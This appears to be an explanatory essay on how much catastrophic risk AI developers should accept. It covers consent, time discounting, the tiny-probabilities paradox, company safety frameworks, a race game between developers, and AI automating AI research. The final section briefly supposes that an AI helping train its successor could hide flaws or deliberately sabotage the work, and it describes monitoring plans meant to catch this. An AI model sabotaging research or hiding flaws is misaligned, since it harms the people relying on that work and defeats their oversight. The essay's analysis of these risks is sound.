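Unlike a surgeon, whose patient can refuse the operation, a developer that builds a superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people, few of whom have agreed to it. In *Full speed ahead*, a response to papers by Bostrom and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over his own chances of living to 65.

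People also differ greatly in how much risk they should accept. Suppose success would leave everyone with 100 more years to live. An 80-year-old who expects to live 10 more years gains on average if the chance of death is below 90%. A 20-year-old who expects 65 more years gains only if it is below 35%, and could wait two decades for a safer system. The acceptable risk also depends on income. In Jones's simpler model with γ at 2, a person who consumes half the US average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for growth of 10%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

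The people who run AI companies may be willing to accept even more risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles. It also warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, because selfish actors might use safer methods to justify going further.

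Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because somebody would object to any policy, and people who die while waiting for a cure didn't consent to the delay. But that doesn't mean the developer should decide. A democratic government can at least weigh the interests of the old and the young, and voters can remove it. For harm on this scale, a cap on risk is easier to defend if someone other than the developer sets it.

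The largest disagreement is about people who don't exist yet. If AI wipes out humanity, it also prevents every later life. Suppose 800 billion people could live in the future and each counts as much as someone alive today. A one-year delay would still mean losing 80 million lives, but extinction would mean losing about 808 billion. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, rather than the whole point needed when only people alive today count. In a post presenting *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that choosing the best timing overall would require this wider perspective, which he left for later work.

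In Jones's model, caring more about the distant future can favour either caution or risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation lives longer. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could develop a safer version thirty years later, nearly all future generations would get longer lives anyway, and the case for risking extinction to get them sooner would largely disappear.

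Extinction would also leave nobody to correct the error that caused it. Taleb and colleagues designed their precautionary principle for this kind of harm, but applying it strictly means ignoring the people who would die during the delay.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Once the future counts for so much, very small probabilities can dominate the calculation. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of risky choice has trouble with such cases. It must have at least one of three unattractive features:

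- A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- A timid theory allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The argument starts with a guaranteed ten years of happy life. The next option offers a million times as many years with a 99% chance of getting them, and each later option again multiplies the years by a million and the chance by 0.99. After 1,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is only about 1 in 23,000. If each option is better than the last, and "better than" is transitive, this long shot is better than the guaranteed ten years, which is a reckless conclusion. A theory can avoid it only by giving up transitivity or rejecting one of the trades, and it is timid if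 it would reject that trade however large the gain.

Francis's summary of the paper gives everyday examples. It would be unreasonably timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win.

Maximizing expected value with no upper limit on value is reckless. Bounding utility avoids this but leads to timidity. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a society 1,000 times as rich as today's would have a utility of 6.999 out of a possible 7. It would refuse a 1-in-6,000 risk of extinction even for infinite consumption. A firm that has reached its cap on the risk of ruin is timid too.

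Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, but this is dangerous when many people do it separately. Suppose developers ignore any risk below 1 in 10,000, and together make 1,000 releases that each carry an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe. They would ignore the risk from every release, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. As with a ruin budget, the threshold has to apply to all the releases together.

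The paradox is a good reason to distrust a calculation that depends on a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a vast future population. It matters much less for AI risk if the chance of catastrophe is near 1%, as in Jones's examples, because no plausible theory lets us ignore a risk that large.

### Safety frameworks as decision rules

In practice, developers set most of these limits themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to adopt a safety framework for advanced AI, in 2023, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

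Anthropic's original framework was a safety-first rule. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarises it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. The framework set no numerical cap on the chance of disaster, but its limit applied regardless of what other companies did.

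Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are strict. For example, a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

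What remains is a mixture of rules:

- Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is close to expected value, with the public included in the sum.
- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is a safety-first rule, but it lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
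- If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to it. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', and both its board and a separate trust have to approve the decision.

Other frameworks have had similar exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice caps risk, but each developer that signs it sets its own cap, by defining in advance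 what risk is acceptable and going ahead only with models that meet the definition.

Anthropic's change was controversial. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the change, says that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. But the author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression of a binding promise. A commenter replies that moving from an unconditional to a conditional commitment is a massive change. The commenter is right about the decision rule. A firm that caps its chance of ruin at 1% "unless competitors exceed it" has no cap when competition is fierce, which is also when the temptation to take risks is greatest.

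### If competitors go ahead anyway

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A small game helps test this argument.

Two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can race or pause. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets $95 billion and the other gets $5 billion. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both companies is 1% if both pause, 8% if one races and 10% if both race. The table shows what a developer earns on average.

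| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | $49.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Developer races | $87.4 billion | $45 billion |

Racing earns more whatever the rival does, so both race and earn $45 billion each. Both would be better off if they both paused.

Suppose a catastrophe would also cost the public $100 trillion. If the rival is going to race anyway, a developer that pauses gives up about $40 billion but lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, which is worth $2 trillion to everyone else. The rival's racing makes pausing expensive for the developer, but it doesn't show that pausing is bad for the world.

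Anthropic makes the stronger claim that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. In the game, the risk would then rise to 12% if a careless rival raced alone. A careful developer would lower the risk by 2 percentage points by staying in the race, so the public should want it to stay.

This may well be true in some cases, but any developer can say it. If each of the two believes it is the careful one, both race and the risk is 10%, rather than the 1% it would be if both paused. A developer also has an interest in judging itself safer than its rivals, so someone without a stake in the answer should make the comparison.

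A conditional promise can solve part of the problem. Suppose each developer promises to pause as long as the other does, and to race if it catches the other cheating. An honest developer earns $49.5 billion. A cheat earns $87.4 billion if nobody notices and $45 billion if the other finds out in time, so cheating no longer pays once the chance of detection is above about 89%. Anthropic's policy includes commitments of this kind for cases where the company can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. In those cases, the current policy lets it continue until it has evidence that its rivals have stopped or fallen behind, whereas an unconditional cap would stop it until it had evidence of safety.

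### AI that does AI research

The most important task developers are now delegating is AI research. An AI that helps train its successor could pass on a hidden flaw or deliberately sabotage the work, and later models may inherit the problem if nobody notices. Faster research also leaves people less time to check each model.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if AI systems' effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

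The main outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year.

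Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the threshold has already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If so, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra roughly estimates a factor of ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. The pace could keep rising if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again.

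On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where research is heading rather than about a single model.

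Acting on expectations is sensible when the evidence arrives late. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Forecasts can also be too low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

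Faster research can use up a risk budget sooner. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the pace rises from two generations a year to four, the yearly risk rises from 2% to 3.9%. The total risk incurred in reaching a given level of capability stays the same only if developers can check each generation just as well in half the time. AI could help with the checks as well as the research, but a flaw in the AI might then affect both.

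Anthropic does not have to stop when it meets the threshold. It plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats, to carry out ambitious security research, and to test its models' alignment systematically. It must delay only if no competitor is close behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's original filing as saying that it will not slow down alone and would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research.

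The public bears most of the risk but can't check the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Zinner notes that the missing material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report on highly capable models has redactions this important. The reviewer can publish its disagreements, but Anthropic makes the final decision.
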